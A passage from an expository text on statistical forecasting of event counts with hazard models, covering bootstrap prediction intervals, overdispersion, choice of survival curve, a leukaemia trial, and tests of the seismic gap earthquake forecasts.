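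A quicker version fixes the number of cases at risk in each month of waiting and redraws only the number of rulings. For month three, the tribunal would draw the number of rulings among 280 cases, each with a 0.429 chance of a ruling. Most draws give between 104 and 136 rulings, or a hazard between about 0.37 and 0.49, which matches the two-standard-error range in the original table.

Both versions fail when every case at risk had the event, or none did. In the claims office's fifth month, all 14 remaining claims settled, so every resample that includes any of them gives a hazard of exactly 1.00, which implies that no claim could stay open into a sixth month. One solution is to draw the hazard from a beta distribution whose parameters are a = events + 1 and b = non-events + 1. For the fifth month, the draws vary around an average of 15/16, or 0.94. For a row like the tribunal's third month,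 this method makes almost no difference.

### Calibration and pivotal methods

An older approach, which Tian and colleagues call the **calibration bootstrap**, keeps the plug-in interval but calculates it at a higher confidence level than the forecaster wants. Escobar and Meeker simulated the Product A data 100,000 times, calculated a plug-in bound from each simulation, and checked how often a new count would stay within it. To get bounds that each held 95% of the time, they had to set the plug-in level at 98.6% for the upper bound and 98.1% for the lower.

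They also tested a **pivotal bootstrap**, which works for the Weibull, the lognormal and related curves. It starts with the same refitted curves as the direct bootstrap but reverses their errors. Suppose the original estimate of beta is 2.5 and a refit to data simulated from that value gives 5, which is twice as large. If the original estimate was also twice the true value, the true beta would be 1.25, so the pivotal method uses 1.25 for that replicate, where the direct method would use 5.

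All three bootstraps reach the stated coverage as the data grow, but their coverage differs in smaller samples. Tian and colleagues compared them on simulated Weibull data, with 5,000 samples for each combination of settings and between 5 and 45 expected failures. The direct and pivotal methods stayed close to the stated coverage whether 5% or 20% of units had failed. When few of the units had failed, the calibration method's lower and upper bounds were both too low. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the method simulating the number of open units, which the forecaster already knows.

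Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2021), in *Constructing Prediction Intervals Using the Likelihood Ratio Statistic*, build an interval by testing possible future outcomes one by one. For each outcome, they fit the model to the past data and that outcome together, first with a single set of parameters and then with one parameter allowed to differ between the two. The interval contains every outcome for which the second fit is not convincingly better. The method also works for counts, and it is useful when no pivotal method exists.

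### Three sets of failure data

The table gives the bounds that Tian and colleagues calculated for the products introduced earlier, with the lower and upper bound in each cell.

| | Product A | Steam-generator tubes | Bearing cages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures so far | 80 | 8 | 6 |
| Units still working | 9,920 | 19,992 | 1,697 |
| Forecast period | 12 months | 7 years | 300 hours of service |
| Plug-in | 23 and 42 | 138 and 180 | 2 and 9 |
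| Direct bootstrap | 20 and 47 | 28 and 4,343 | 1 and 12 |
| Pivotal bootstrap | 20 and 47 | 23 and 1,890 | 1 and 20 |
| Calibration bootstrap | 20 and 46 | Not computable | 1 and 12 |

These are one-sided 95% bounds. The count should fall below the lower bound 5% of the time and above the upper bound 5% of the time, so each pair makes a 90% interval. Escobar and Meeker recommend building intervals from two such bounds because one error is usually more serious than the other. For instance, a company that has to set aside money for warranty claims cares mostly about the upper bound.

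For Product A, the plug-in interval is 19 failures wide and the direct bootstrap interval is 27. A manager who relied on the plug-in bound and kept 42 spare parts would run out more often than one year in 20.

For the steam-generator tubes, the plug-in bounds of 138 and 180 leave out much of the uncertainty, because they treat the estimated beta of 2.53 as certain when it comes from only eight cracks. Weibull curves with very different betas can produce eight cracks by the end of year three. By the end of year ten, there would be about 40 more cracks with a beta of 1.5, about 160 more with 2.53, and about 960 more with 4. The three yearly inspection results are about half as likely with a beta of 1.5 or 4 as with 2.53, a difference far too small to rule out either value.

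The direct bootstrap's upper bound of 4,343 is more than a fifth of all the tubes. Tian and colleagues say that bounds like this may have little practical meaning except as a warning that the uncertainty is huge. The calibration method failed because the plug-in level it needed was practically 100%. In simulations with about five failures among several thousand units, the pivotal method had better coverage than the direct bootstrap, so its upper bound of 1,890 is probably the better one here. An operator would do better to inspect the tubes again after year four than to plan around either number.

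The bearing cages entered service at different times, so the number that will fail follows a Poisson-binomial distribution. Escobar and Meeker group the cages by hours of service. Each of the 288 newest cages, with about 50 hours, has a 0.08% chance of failing in the next 300 hours, so together they contribute 0.22 expected failures. Each of the 122 cages with about 1,050 hours has a 0.48% chance, and together they contribute 0.59. The total across all groups is 5.06. The manufacturer was redesigning the cage and needed to know how many more might fail before it could produce and install the new ones. With only six past failures to estimate from, it would prepare for 12 more or 20, depending on whether it used the direct or the pivotal bootstrap.

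All the bounds also depend on the Weibull curve being the right shape, which no bootstrap from that curve can check.

### Patients who join late or drop out

Clinical trials are more complicated because patients join at different times, differ in their characteristics, and sometimes drop out before the trial ends. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Future Event Counts at Interim Analyses of Time-to-Event Trials*, Ratti, Perlino and colleagues extend the direct bootstrap to handle these complications. They fit one model for the event and another for loss to follow-up. Each simulated patient keeps a real patient's characteristics and start date, and gets a simulated event time and a simulated dropout time. The earlier of the two goes into the simulated data if it falls before the date of the analysis. They then refit both models and calculate each real patient's chance of having the event in the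 forecast period before dropping out, much as the tribunal uses separate hazards for rulings and withdrawals.

The method was tested on simulated trials in 72 scenarios, with 1,000 data sets of 1,000 patients per scenario and 1,000 bootstrap replicates per data set. Patients joined over three years, and half were still event-free and under observation at the time of the forecast. The scenarios varied in the effect of the treatment, the dropout rate, how long the trial had run, and whether the forecast covered one year or four. Patients who had joined earlier were more likely to drop out.

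The 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true count at least about 95% of the time in every scenario. Plug-in intervals always contained it less often. Their coverage improved when the trial had run for longer, but stayed well below 95% for four-year forecasts. The problem is worse for long forecasts because an error in the fitted curve affects every year of the forecast.

In this test, the fitted model had the same form as the one that generated the data. A second set of simulations included more flexible curves, which also had coverage close to 95%. But those data also came from a Weibull curve, so the simulations could not show what happens when real hazards change shape after the forecast date. The childhood leukaemia trial in the same paper, described in the next section, does show this.

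The method also assumes that recruitment has finished and that every event reaches the database without delay. An organiser who is still recruiting would have to simulate the new patients as well.

### When one shock affects every case

The intervals so far in this section assume that cases are independent, an assumption the expected count doesn't require. Suppose staffing, illness and other conditions multiply all of the tribunal's hazards in a given month by the same random number, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. Every hazard might then be 1.2 times its usual value in a good month and 0.8 times in a bad one.

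This shock adds about (0.20 × 24.2)² = 23.5 to the variance of the July count. The standard deviation rises from 4.0 to 6.3, and the 95% range widens from 16–32 rulings to about 12–37. Statisticians call variation beyond what independent cases would produce **overdispersion**.

Adding more cases does not average this out, because the shock affects all of them in the same direction.

| Open cases | Expected rulings | SD if independent | SD with shared shock | SD with shared shock, as share of expected |
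|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.2 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 242 | 12.7 | 50 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 2,424 | 40 | 486 | 20% |

With 10,000 cases, an interval that assumes cases resolve independently would be only about a twelfth as wide as it should be. Ignoring shared shocks does the most damage on large lists, where people also tend to trust a forecast most.

A shock widens the interval more when more cases share it. If the smaller tribunal had ten judges with ten typical cases each, and each judge had a separate 20% multiplier, the standard deviation would be only 4.3, because one judge's slow month would often coincide with another's fast one. A budget cut or a new filing system is therefore a bigger concern for a forecaster than one judge's holiday, since it can affect every judge at once.

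Banks face the same problem when they forecast how many borrowers will default. *Modeling portfolio loss distribution under infectious defaults and immunization* (2025) describes how defaults cluster, especially in recessions. *Modelling corporate defaults* (2018) warns that banks ignoring the dependence between defaults may hold too little capital to cover their losses.

Researchers disagree about why defaults cluster. *Model risk on credit risk* (2015) lists three explanations: firms may share an economic environment, one firm's default may damage others, or there may be a risk that nobody had recorded. The paper calls the third the "Enron effect", after the energy company whose collapse led people to reassess the risk of unconnected firms. *Default clustering in large portfolios* (2011) cites work by Das, Duffie, Kapadia and Saita, which found that shared economic conditions explain much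 but not all of the clustering in the United States. Later researchers have disputed whether contagion between firms is needed to explain the rest.

At a single tribunal, a budget cut would slow every case, a ruling in a test case might settle dozens of similar ones, and an unrecorded change of policy could affect a whole category. For next month's interval, how much the total count has varied in the past matters more than which of these caused the variation.

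The tribunal can estimate the size of the shared shock from its own history. For each past month, it divides the actual number of rulings by the number its hazards would have predicted. Suppose these ratios have a standard deviation of 26%. For a list like July's, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 4.0 rulings on an expected 24.2, or 17%. Subtracting the variances and taking the square root gives √(0.26² − 0.17²), or about 20%, for the shared shock. With only 12 monthly ratios, this estimate is rough, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 41%.

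To include the shock in a bootstrap, the forecaster draws one multiplier for each replicate and applies it to every open case's hazard before working out the count. Drawing a separate multiplier for each case would be a mistake because the multipliers would cancel out across the list.

Shared shocks also cause error in the estimated hazards. The larger tribunal's third-month hazard comes from 280 cases, but those cases were in their third month in only four calendar months, March to June. If each month had its own 20% shock, the average over four months would be off by about 10%, even with millions of cases. The usual standard error, 0.030 on a hazard of 0.429, is only 7%. Resampling individual cases misses this error too, because every resample draws on the same four months.

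The table gives the uncertainty in the July forecast for the smaller tribunal's 100 cases when the forecast uses the larger tribunal's hazards and both tribunals have the same monthly shocks.

| Source of error | Standard deviation, in rulings |
|---|---|
| Luck in individual cases | 4.0 |
| Limited number of past cases | 1.1 |
| Shocks in the months that supplied the hazards | 2.2 |
| Shock in July | 4.8 |
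| All combined | 6.7 |

The combined figure is smaller than the sum because the errors are independent and partly cancel, so their squares add. More past cases would reduce only the 1.1. A longer history would reduce both the 1.1 and the 2.2, but nothing in the archive can reduce the 4.8. To narrow the interval much further, the tribunal would need information about July itself, such as how many judges will be available.

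Dependence can also make the interval too wide. If the tribunal has 25 hearing slots in July and always fills them, it will issue close to 25 rulings, and a range of 16 to 32 overstates the uncertainty. Fixed capacity also causes a problem with the expected count. If the number of open cases doubled, the count forecast from past hazards would double too, but the tribunal would still have only 25 slots. Before applying past hazards to a much longer list, a forecaster should find out whether the office could handle the extra cases.

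## When the hazard has the wrong shape

The larger tribunal's life table ends at month six, with 5% of cases still open. Any forecast for those cases has to assume a hazard after month six, because the tribunal has never observed a case through its seventh month.

Suppose an office with the same six hazards has 100 open cases that have each waited exactly six months. The table shows how many rulings to expect if the hazard stays at 0.5, halves every month (0.25, 0.125 and so on), or is zero because the remaining cases can never resolve. A case might never resolve because the parties have moved away or the court has lost the file.

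| Hazard after month six | Month 7 | Month 8 | Month 9 | Months 10 to 18 | Open after month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Halves every month | 25 | 9.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 57.8 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In the second row, more than half of the cases never resolve, although the hazard never reaches zero, because the hazards shrink so fast that they add up to only 0.5. For every case to resolve eventually, the hazards of all future months have to add up to infinity, which can happen if they decline more slowly. For example, a hazard of 3/k in month k would also fall towards zero, but only two or three of the 100 cases would still be open after month 18. The beta-geometric hazard falls in this slower way. A forecast that assumes the hazard "tails off" therefore also has to specify how fast.

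The tribunal's records fit all these assumptions equally well. The choice hardly matters for its July list, because only five of the 235 open cases have waited longer than the table covers, and the first and third rows differ by 2.5 rulings on a forecast of about 85. It could matter much more in an office that has been open longer. If the tribunal had opened 100 cases a month for ten years, it would have about ten open cases older than six months under a constant hazard of 0.5, but about 575 if the last 5% of each cohort never resolved. A forecaster who applied the 0.5 hazard to those 575 cases would predict nearly 290 rulings on top of the true monthly total of 95.

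The number of old cases on the list is therefore good evidence about the hazard at waits longer than the table covers. But cases also stay on the list when clerks forget to record that they closed, so someone has to check a few of the files. After that, watching the old cases for a month can rule out a high hazard. If ten of them all go the month without a ruling, a monthly hazard of 0.5 is hard to believe, since it would produce that result only once in 1,024 tries.

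### Cases that never resolve

A forecaster can build the never-resolving cases into the model. If c is their share of new cases, and R_k is the survival share among all the others, then

S_k = c + (1 − c) × R_k

Medical statisticians call this a **cure model**, because their never-resolving cases are patients whose disease will not come back. The share of never-resolving cases among those still open after k periods is c / S_k, which grows as the other cases resolve. If c is 3% at the tribunal, never-resolving cases make up 30% of the cases still open after five months and 60% of those still open after six. At most 40 of the 100 old cases in the table above could then ever get a ruling.

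Estimating c is difficult. The tribunal knows only that it is at most 5%, the share of cases still open when its table ends. To estimate it more precisely, the analyst needs records long enough for the survival curve to flatten. Even then, a flat curve shows only that the hazard is very low over the observed range, so the analyst can't distinguish a case that will take 50 years from one that will never resolve. This distinction doesn't matter for a forecast of the coming year.

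If the records stop while the curve is still falling, the estimate of c depends on the formula for the other cases. A formula with a long tail implies that the open cases are slow, while one with a short tail implies that they will never resolve.

### Curves that agree until the records stop

Fitting a curve is the usual way to extend a forecast past the table, but curves that match the same records can differ greatly beyond them. Tian and colleagues compare the Weibull with the lognormal and the Fréchet, choosing the constants so that all three curves match at the point where 1% of units have failed and at the end of the observed range. In the **lognormal**, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution. The **Fréchet** is the distribution of one divided by a Weibull waiting time, and it has a very long tail.

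The table applies their method to 1,000 machines that started together. By the end of the first year, 100 have failed. The Weibull curve has a beta of 2, and the other two curves match it at 10 failures and at 100.

| Curve | Failed by month 6 | By month 12 | By month 24 | By month 36 | Forecast for year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 26 | 100 | 344 | 613 | 244 |
| Lognormal | 29 | 100 | 253 | 380 | 153 |
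| Fréchet | 31 | 100 | 217 | 300 | 117 |

At month six, the curves differ by at most five failures, about one standard deviation of the count, so an analyst could not choose between them from these records. Yet the Weibull forecast for the second year is more than twice the Fréchet forecast. A bootstrap from any one of the curves would not reveal how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve.

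Since it is seldom clear from the data which curve is right, Tian and colleagues recommend choosing one based on how the units fail. A lognormal curve suits damage that grows by many small random multiplications, such as a crack spreading through metal under repeated stress, or corrosion in microelectronics. A Weibull curve suits a system that fails when the first of many similar parts does, as a chain breaks at its weakest link. A Fréchet curve would suit a system that fails only when the last of many parts does. The records help in one situation, when wear depends on use and some owners use a product far more than others, because the heaviest users' units show early what will happen to everyone else's.

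When nobody knows the mechanism, Tian and colleagues suggest comparing forecasts from several curves. They add that engineers often default to the Weibull because it predicts the most failures in such comparisons, which makes it the conservative choice. But it is conservative only when predicting too few events does more harm than predicting too many, as it does for a manufacturer ordering spare parts. A trial organiser who expects too many relapses will schedule the final analysis too early, and a court that expects too many rulings will underestimate its backlog.

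### Splines and fitted tails

A Weibull has only two constants, so its early hazards largely determine its late ones. Adding a third constant loosens this link, as in the **generalized gamma** distribution, which includes the Weibull and the lognormal as special cases.

**Spline** models are more flexible still. For a Weibull, the logarithm of −log S is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time. Royston and Parmar's version replaces that line with a smooth curve made of pieces that join at points called knots. With more knots, the curve can bend more often. Past the last observed event it continues as a straight line, so the forecast there is a Weibull again. But the slope of this final piece comes mostly from the cases that took longest to resolve, whereas an ordinary Weibull uses one slope for all waiting times.

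Another approach uses the life table for as long as it is reliable and a formula after that. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Future Event Counts at Interim Analyses of Time-to-Event Trials* describes one such method, by Fang and Su, which looks for points where the hazard changes. It uses the Kaplan–Meier estimate up to the last of these points and an exponential or Weibull curve from there on.

At the larger tribunal, a hybrid would keep the table for the first three months and then use the pooled hazard of 0.5 from months four to six. Applying that hazard to month seven is still an assumption.

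### The childhood leukaemia trial

The same paper tests these choices on data from a real trial, which recruited children with high-risk acute lymphoblastic leukaemia from 2010 onwards and gave half of them four extra weekly doses of the drug asparaginase. Resistance to treatment, relapse, a second cancer and death all counted as events. By 1 June 2017, 164 of the 804 patients in the analysis had had an event. The statisticians fitted 13 models to the records as they stood on that date, and used a bootstrap to get a 95% interval from each model for the number of further events by June 2021.

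The actual count was 62. This was below the intervals from the Weibull, the lognormal and the log-logistic (a curve similar in shape to the lognormal), but inside the intervals from the generalized gamma and all nine spline models.

Two standard scores for comparing the fits were available in 2017, and a lower score is better on both. Each starts from how improbable the model makes the observed data, then adds a penalty for each constant in the model. The penalty per constant is 2 points in the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the logarithm of the number of patients, here 6.7, in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

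| Model | Constants | AIC | BIC | Interval contained the 62 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized gamma | 4 | 1133.8 | 1152.6 | Yes |
| Splines with one knot | 4 | 1136.4 to 1137.3 | 1155.2 to 1156.1 | Yes |
| Splines with two knots | 5 | 1134.4 to 1136.8 | 1157.8 to 1160.3 | Yes |
| Splines with three knots | 6 | 1135.0 to 1137.5 | 1163.1 to 1165.6 | Yes |
| Lognormal | 3 | 1141.6 | 1155.7 | No |
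| Log-logistic | 3 | 1153.9 | 1168.0 | No |
| Weibull | 3 | 1159.6 | 1173.6 | No |

The Weibull and the log-logistic came last on both AIC and BIC, a clear warning against using them. The lognormal came behind every flexible model on AIC but third of the 13 models on BIC, ahead of eight spline models whose intervals turned out to be right. The best three-knot spline improved the fit by 12.6 points over the lognormal and used three more constants. The penalty for those constants is 6 points in AIC and 20 in BIC, so the spline scored better than the lognormal on AIC but worse on BIC. Neither score measures how well a model forecasts later events, and the quadratic curve for the subscription customers also fitted well but forecast badly.

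Comparing several curves would not necessarily have helped either. The three simple models gave similar forecasts because all three were too inflexible in much the same way, so a forecaster who tried only those three might have been falsely reassured. Plots were more informative. The simple models require suitably transformed survival shares to form straight lines, and the trial's statisticians found that they curved. The statisticians advise checking what each model implies about the years ahead as well as its score.

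Extrapolation can explain only part of the error. By June 2017, the earliest patients had been in the trial for about seven years, so for any child who joined after mid-2014, the four-year forecast covered only waiting times that the trial had already observed in other children. An inflexible curve can be wrong within the range of the data as well as beyond it. A forecaster could have checked for such errors by fitting each model to the records up to mid-2015 and comparing its forecast with the events of the next two years.

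This is one trial with one final count, so it cannot show which of the ten successful models was best. The simulations described earlier suggest that the flexible models forecast almost as well as a Weibull even when a Weibull is adequate.

### Forecasting earthquakes from the time since the last one

Choosing a curve from the mechanism, as Tian and colleagues recommend, requires understanding the mechanism. Seismologists had a persuasive explanation of large earthquakes. The plates of the Earth's crust move steadily, but friction locks their edges together, so strain builds up until an edge slips in a large earthquake. This releases the strain, and the next large earthquake should not come until the strain has built up again. A stretch of plate boundary that has gone a long time without a large earthquake is called a **seismic gap**, and on this view it is the most likely place for the next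 one. LibreTexts' *The Seismic Gap Theory* compares this to waiting for a bus.

Nishenko (1989), in *Circum-Pacific Seismic Potential 1989-1999*, turned this idea into probabilities for zones around the Pacific. He first estimated each zone's average interval between large earthquakes, where he could from historical records or the ages of shorelines and corals that past earthquakes had lifted. For zones with neither, he divided the distance the fault slipped in its latest large earthquake by the speed of the plates. A slip of four metres at five centimetres a year, for example, would give 80 years. Nishenko noted that this method assumes no slow slipping between earthquakes, so it gives the shortest possible interval and the highest possible probability.

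He then assumed that intervals follow a lognormal curve around the average. He estimated the spread of this curve from faults with well-known histories and used the same value, 0.215, in every zone, so most intervals are within about a fifth of the average. Finally, he divided by the survival share, as for open cases. In a zone with an average interval of 100 years, the chance of a large earthquake in the next ten years is about 1% when 50 years have passed since the last one, 20% after 80 years and 45% after 120. Under a constant hazard, it would be about 10% every time. Nishenko also allowed for error in the average, which makes the rise less steep.

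Nishenko's most confident forecast was for Parkfield, California, where he gave a magnitude 6 earthquake a 93% chance by 1999 and a chance of over 99% by 2009. It came in 2004, within the twenty-year window but not the ten-year one. To support the method, he cited an earlier forecast of the 1985 earthquake at Valparaíso, Chile, and mapped other successes since 1940. But a map of successes cannot show how often forecasts fail. His own forecast could be tested fairly because he had published a probability for every zone in advance.

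### The five-year and ten-year tests

In *New Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, Kagan and Jackson (1995) carried out the first test, using earthquakes from 1989 to 1994. Nishenko's probabilities added up to an expected 9.2 zones with an earthquake of at least the size he had specified, but only two earthquakes qualified. If his probabilities were right, a shortfall that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

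Kagan and Jackson gave three reasons for the excess. Nishenko had included some zones because each had produced two or more large earthquakes in past centuries, so his sample favoured zones that had recently had more earthquakes than usual. He had also left out the open intervals before a zone's first recorded earthquake and after its last, which is the same mistake as tabulating only closed cases. Suppose a zone's records run from 1750 to 1989 and contain earthquakes in 1850 and 1900. The only complete interval is 50 years, but two earthquakes in 239 years suggest an average closer to 120. Finally, he had assumed that a zone releases all its strain in earthquakes of one characteristic size, but smaller and larger earthquakes release a considerable part of it, which leaves less for the ones he was forecasting.

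Rong, Jackson and Kagan (2003), in *Seismic Gaps and Earthquakes*, repeated the test with ten years of data and 98 zones. They compared Nishenko's forecast with one that gave each zone a constant hazard, based on where earthquakes occurred between 1977 and 1988. Because earthquake magnitudes are uncertain, they used two catalogues and also tried lowering the required magnitude by 0.5.

| Required magnitude | Nishenko's forecast | Constant-hazard forecast | Qualifying earthquakes, by catalogue |
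|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 17.5 | 3.3 | 5 and 5 |
| Lowered by 0.5 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 13 and 12 |

With the original magnitudes, Nishenko's forecast total was more than three times the observed total, while the constant-hazard forecast was too low by an amount that chance could easily explain. With the lower threshold, both forecasts were close enough to the observed total to pass.

A forecast can get the total number of earthquakes right and still give the wrong zones high probabilities, so Rong and colleagues also scored each forecast zone by zone. The score adds log p for each zone that had an earthquake and log(1 − p) for each zone that did not, where p is the zone's forecast probability. An earthquake in a zone with a 0.5% forecast therefore lowers the score far more than one in a zone with a 50% forecast. Relative to the constant-hazard forecast, Nishenko's forecast scored much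 worse than it should have if his probabilities had been right, at both thresholds and in both catalogues. The constant-hazard forecast was the better of the two, but at the lower threshold its own score was worse than chance could explain.

These results are evidence against Nishenko's probabilities, but weaker evidence on whether the hazard rises with the wait. Each of Kagan and Jackson's three reasons makes the average interval too short, which would inflate a forecast whatever the shape of the hazard. Nishenko's ranking of the zones may have had some value. In one catalogue, the five zones that had earthquakes had an average forecast of 40%, compared with 18% for all 98 zones. In the other catalogue, their average was only 22%. Five earthquakes are too few to show whether the ranking was useful.

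### The 1979 map

An older forecast allows a more direct test of whether the hazard rises with waiting time. In 1979, McCann, Nishenko and two colleagues published a map that ranked Pacific zones mainly by the time since their last large earthquake, with red for the highest potential, orange for the next and green for the lowest. Over 40 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more struck in the following ten years. Kagan and Jackson (1991), in *Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, found that these earthquakes had tended to occur outside the quiet zones. Rong and colleagues extended the test to the end of 1998. The table gives averages over three sets of magnitude measurements.

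| Zones | Number | Share with an earthquake of magnitude 7+ | Magnitude 7+ earthquakes per zone | Share with one of magnitude 7.5+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 17 | 28% | 0.39 | 10% |
| Orange | 34 | 52% | 1.15 | 23% |
| Green | 36 | 44% | 1.13 | 26% |

The map gave no probabilities, so Rong and colleagues had to choose some. If a red zone had been one and a half times as likely as an orange one to have an earthquake, the chance of so few red zones having one would have been about 1 in 3,000. The shares were consistent with all zones being equally likely to have an earthquake.

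They also counted every earthquake, including repeats in the same zone, and concluded that red zones were significantly less active than the others. The 99.6% confidence level for that conclusion is too high because the calculation treats earthquakes as independent, although they often come in clusters. For instance, one orange zone had two earthquakes above magnitude 7 on 21 April 1995.

Nishenko and Sykes (1993) replied to the first test of the map in *Comment on "Seismic gap hypothesis"*. According to Rong and colleagues, the debate was mainly about how to read the map and which earthquakes should count, and the map's defenders held that it applied only to earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 and above. Rong and colleagues therefore reran their test with that threshold. The chance of so few earthquakes in red zones was 2% if those zones had been one and a half times as likely to have one, and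 0.1% if they had been twice as likely. By 2003, Rong and colleagues had seen no published reply to the 1995 test of Nishenko's probabilities.

The map could have failed in this way even if the theory of strain were correct, because zones differ in how often they have earthquakes. Suppose half the zones average one large earthquake every 50 years and half average one every 200 years, with a constant hazard in each. Among zones that have been quiet for a century, only 18% are the more active kind, and the average hazard is about 0.8% a year, compared with 1.25% across all zones. A map based on elapsed time would colour these quiet zones red, although most of them are the less active kind. This is the same sorting as with the office's fast and slow cases, and it could hide a gentle rise in hazard within each zone.

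Nishenko's later forecast dealt with this problem by comparing how long each zone had waited with that zone's average interval. A forecaster who treats all old cases as "due" makes the mistake he corrected.

### Renewal models after the tests

Seismologists continued to use elapsed time. In *A physically-based earthquake recurrence model for estimation of long-term earthquake probabilities*, Ellsworth, Matthews and Nadeau (1999), with Nishenko as a co-author, proposed a model in which earthquakes recur less regularly. *A Brownian model for recurrent earthquakes* (Matthews, Ellsworth and Reasenberg, 2002) set out the theory. In this model, the load on a fault rises steadily, but random disturbances push it up and down. When the load reaches a threshold, the fault ruptures and the load drops back to its starting level. Statisticians call this a **renewal model** because each event restarts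 the process.

The resulting waiting times follow the **Brownian passage time** (BPT) distribution. Its hazard starts at zero, rises to a maximum near the average interval and then falls slightly to a steady level. That level is 1/(2α²) times the average earthquake rate, where α measures how irregular the intervals are. Ellsworth and colleagues examined 37 series of repeated earthquakes and suggested a provisional α of 0.5, which puts the steady level at twice the average rate. Nishenko's value of 0.215 would put it at nearly 11 times the average rate.

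For the zone with an average interval of 100 years, an α of 0.5 gives a ten-year probability of 10% after 50 years, 16% after 80 and 19% after 120. Nishenko's curve gave 1%, 20% and 45% for the same waits. With an α of 0.5, a long wait still raises the forecast, but an overdue earthquake is never close to certain. For Parkfield, Ellsworth and colleagues estimated an annual probability of between 1 in 13 and 1 in 10. At those rates, the chance of waiting at least another five years was about 60% to 67%, so an earthquake in 2004 was unremarkable.

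Rong and colleagues objected to the start of this curve, where the model rules out an immediate second rupture of the same fault. They called that claim "dangerously misleading" as a guide to safety. When they looked at pairs of nearby earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more, the most common interval was close to zero. They acknowledged that it is debatable whether the second earthquake in such a pair repeats the first or ruptures a neighbouring stretch. If it ruptures a neighbouring stretch, the model and the objection can both be right, because the first stretch may be safer after its earthquake while the surrounding region is more dangerous. The forecast then depends on whether the open case is that stretch or the region.

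Data from a single fault will rarely settle the shape of the hazard. Parsons gives the example of the south Hayward fault near San Francisco, where geologists have dated a fairly long series of earthquakes, on average 151 years apart. Even that series does little to distinguish a constant hazard from a lognormal, Weibull or BPT curve.

### Official forecasts in Japan

The Japanese government's earthquake committee still uses elapsed time, updating its probabilities every January to account for another year having passed, according to Kyodo News' *Chance of Japan's Nankai Trough megaquake raised to 80%* (2025). A forecast can therefore rise just because no earthquake has occurred. In one such update, the 30-year probability of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.4 off Miyagi rose from 76–93% to 79–95%, according to Adnkronos' *Megaquake Probability Off Nemuro Rises to around 90 Pct*.

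The forecast for the Nankai Trough, off Japan's Pacific coast, depends heavily on the choice of model. The trough last ruptured in 1944 and 1946, and its great earthquakes have come every 90 to 150 years. In January 2025 the committee put the chance of another within 30 years at about 80%. That September it replaced this figure with two ranges. The first, 60% to 94.5% or higher, comes from a model in which a larger earthquake leads to a longer wait for the next. The model relies on records of how far past earthquakes lifted the ground at a single port. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025) reports that this range widened partly because of doubts about those records. The second, 20% to 50%, uses only the intervals between earthquakes and the BPT curve, which Science Japan describes as the method for Japan's other earthquakes.

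The committee said it was difficult to determine which method was better, according to Asia Business Daily. The next 30 years will not show which is better, because both ranges are compatible with an earthquake occurring in that time or not.

A confident forecast for one place can also draw attention away from other places. For years, Japan concentrated its earthquake prediction research on Tokai, the eastern end of the same trough, which had not ruptured in the 1940s. In January 1995, a much less prominent fault ruptured at Kobe, far from Tokai. Scientists had listed it among 12 faults that needed watching, but according to LibreTexts, officials had taken no action.

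## When the hazard changes with the calendar

A case's chance of a ruling can depend on the date as well as on how long it has waited, as it does when half the staff take their holidays in August. To allow for this, write the hazard as h(k, t), where k is the month of waiting and t is the calendar month. The life table has only one number for each k, which is an average over the past months in the records:

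h_k = sum over t of w_k(t) × h(k, t)

The weight w_k(t) is the share of row k's at-risk cases that were in their k-th month of waiting during calendar month t. In the larger tribunal's table, 70 cases reached their third month of waiting in each of March, April, May and June. The hazard of 0.429 is therefore an average over those four months, each with a weight of one quarter. The July forecast uses this average in place of h(3, July), which nobody has observed yet.

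### Short records and old cohorts

When records are short, each row of the table averages over a different set of months. Suppose a flu outbreak halved all the tribunal's hazards in June, after five normal months.

| Month of waiting, k | Months in the average | Normal hazard | Estimate after a slow June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January to June | 0.100 | 0.092 |
| 2 | February to June | 0.222 | 0.200 |
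| 3 | March to June | 0.429 | 0.375 |
| 4 | April to June | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| 5 | May and June | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 6 | June | 0.500 | 0.250 |

June was equally bad for every case, but it makes up only a sixth of the first row and all of the sixth row, so an analyst looking at the last column would wrongly think that cases start to get stuck after four months. With ten years of records, one bad June would hardly change any row.

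Even with longer records, hazards for long waits can come only from the oldest cohorts, because a cohort provides hazards only for waits it has already reached. An office that needs a hazard for the tenth year of waiting has to use cases that started about ten years ago, perhaps under different rules. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal estimates a survival curve for how long mathematical conjectures stay open and warns that the last hundred years of the curve contain few data points. Those points can come only from very old conjectures, posed when there were far fewer mathematicians.

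### Slowdowns and speed-ups

On 1 July the smaller tribunal has 100 open cases. Suppose a budget cut halves every hazard that day. The expected number of July rulings from the 40 newest cases is then 40 × 0.05 = 2, which leaves 38 open for August instead of 36. The expected number from these cases in August is 38 × 0.111 = 4.2. The table gives totals for all four cohorts under this change and three others. The October figures assume that the normal hazard stays at 0.5 after the sixth month.

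| | July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast made on 1 July | 24.2 | 26.2 | 22.8 | 13.4 |
| Hazards halve permanently | 12.1 | 15.7 | 16.8 | 13.8 |
| Hazards halve in July only | 12.1 | 31.5 | 26.1 | 15.2 |
| Hazards rise by half permanently | 36.4 | 31.4 | 21.7 | 7.9 |
| Hazards rise by half in July only | 36.4 | 20.9 | 19.5 | 11.6 |

After a permanent halving of the tribunal's hazards, the expected count is 50% below the forecast in July, 40% below in August and 26% below in September. By October it is slightly above the forecast, even though the hazards are still half what they were, because about 55 cases are still open at the end of September instead of 27.

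A forecaster who updates the list of open cases every month but keeps the old hazards does worse than one who doesn't update the list. On 1 August the tribunal has 12 more open cases than expected, so the old hazards give a forecast of 31.5 rulings for August, twice the correct expected number of 15.7. The forecast made a month earlier, 26.2, was closer.

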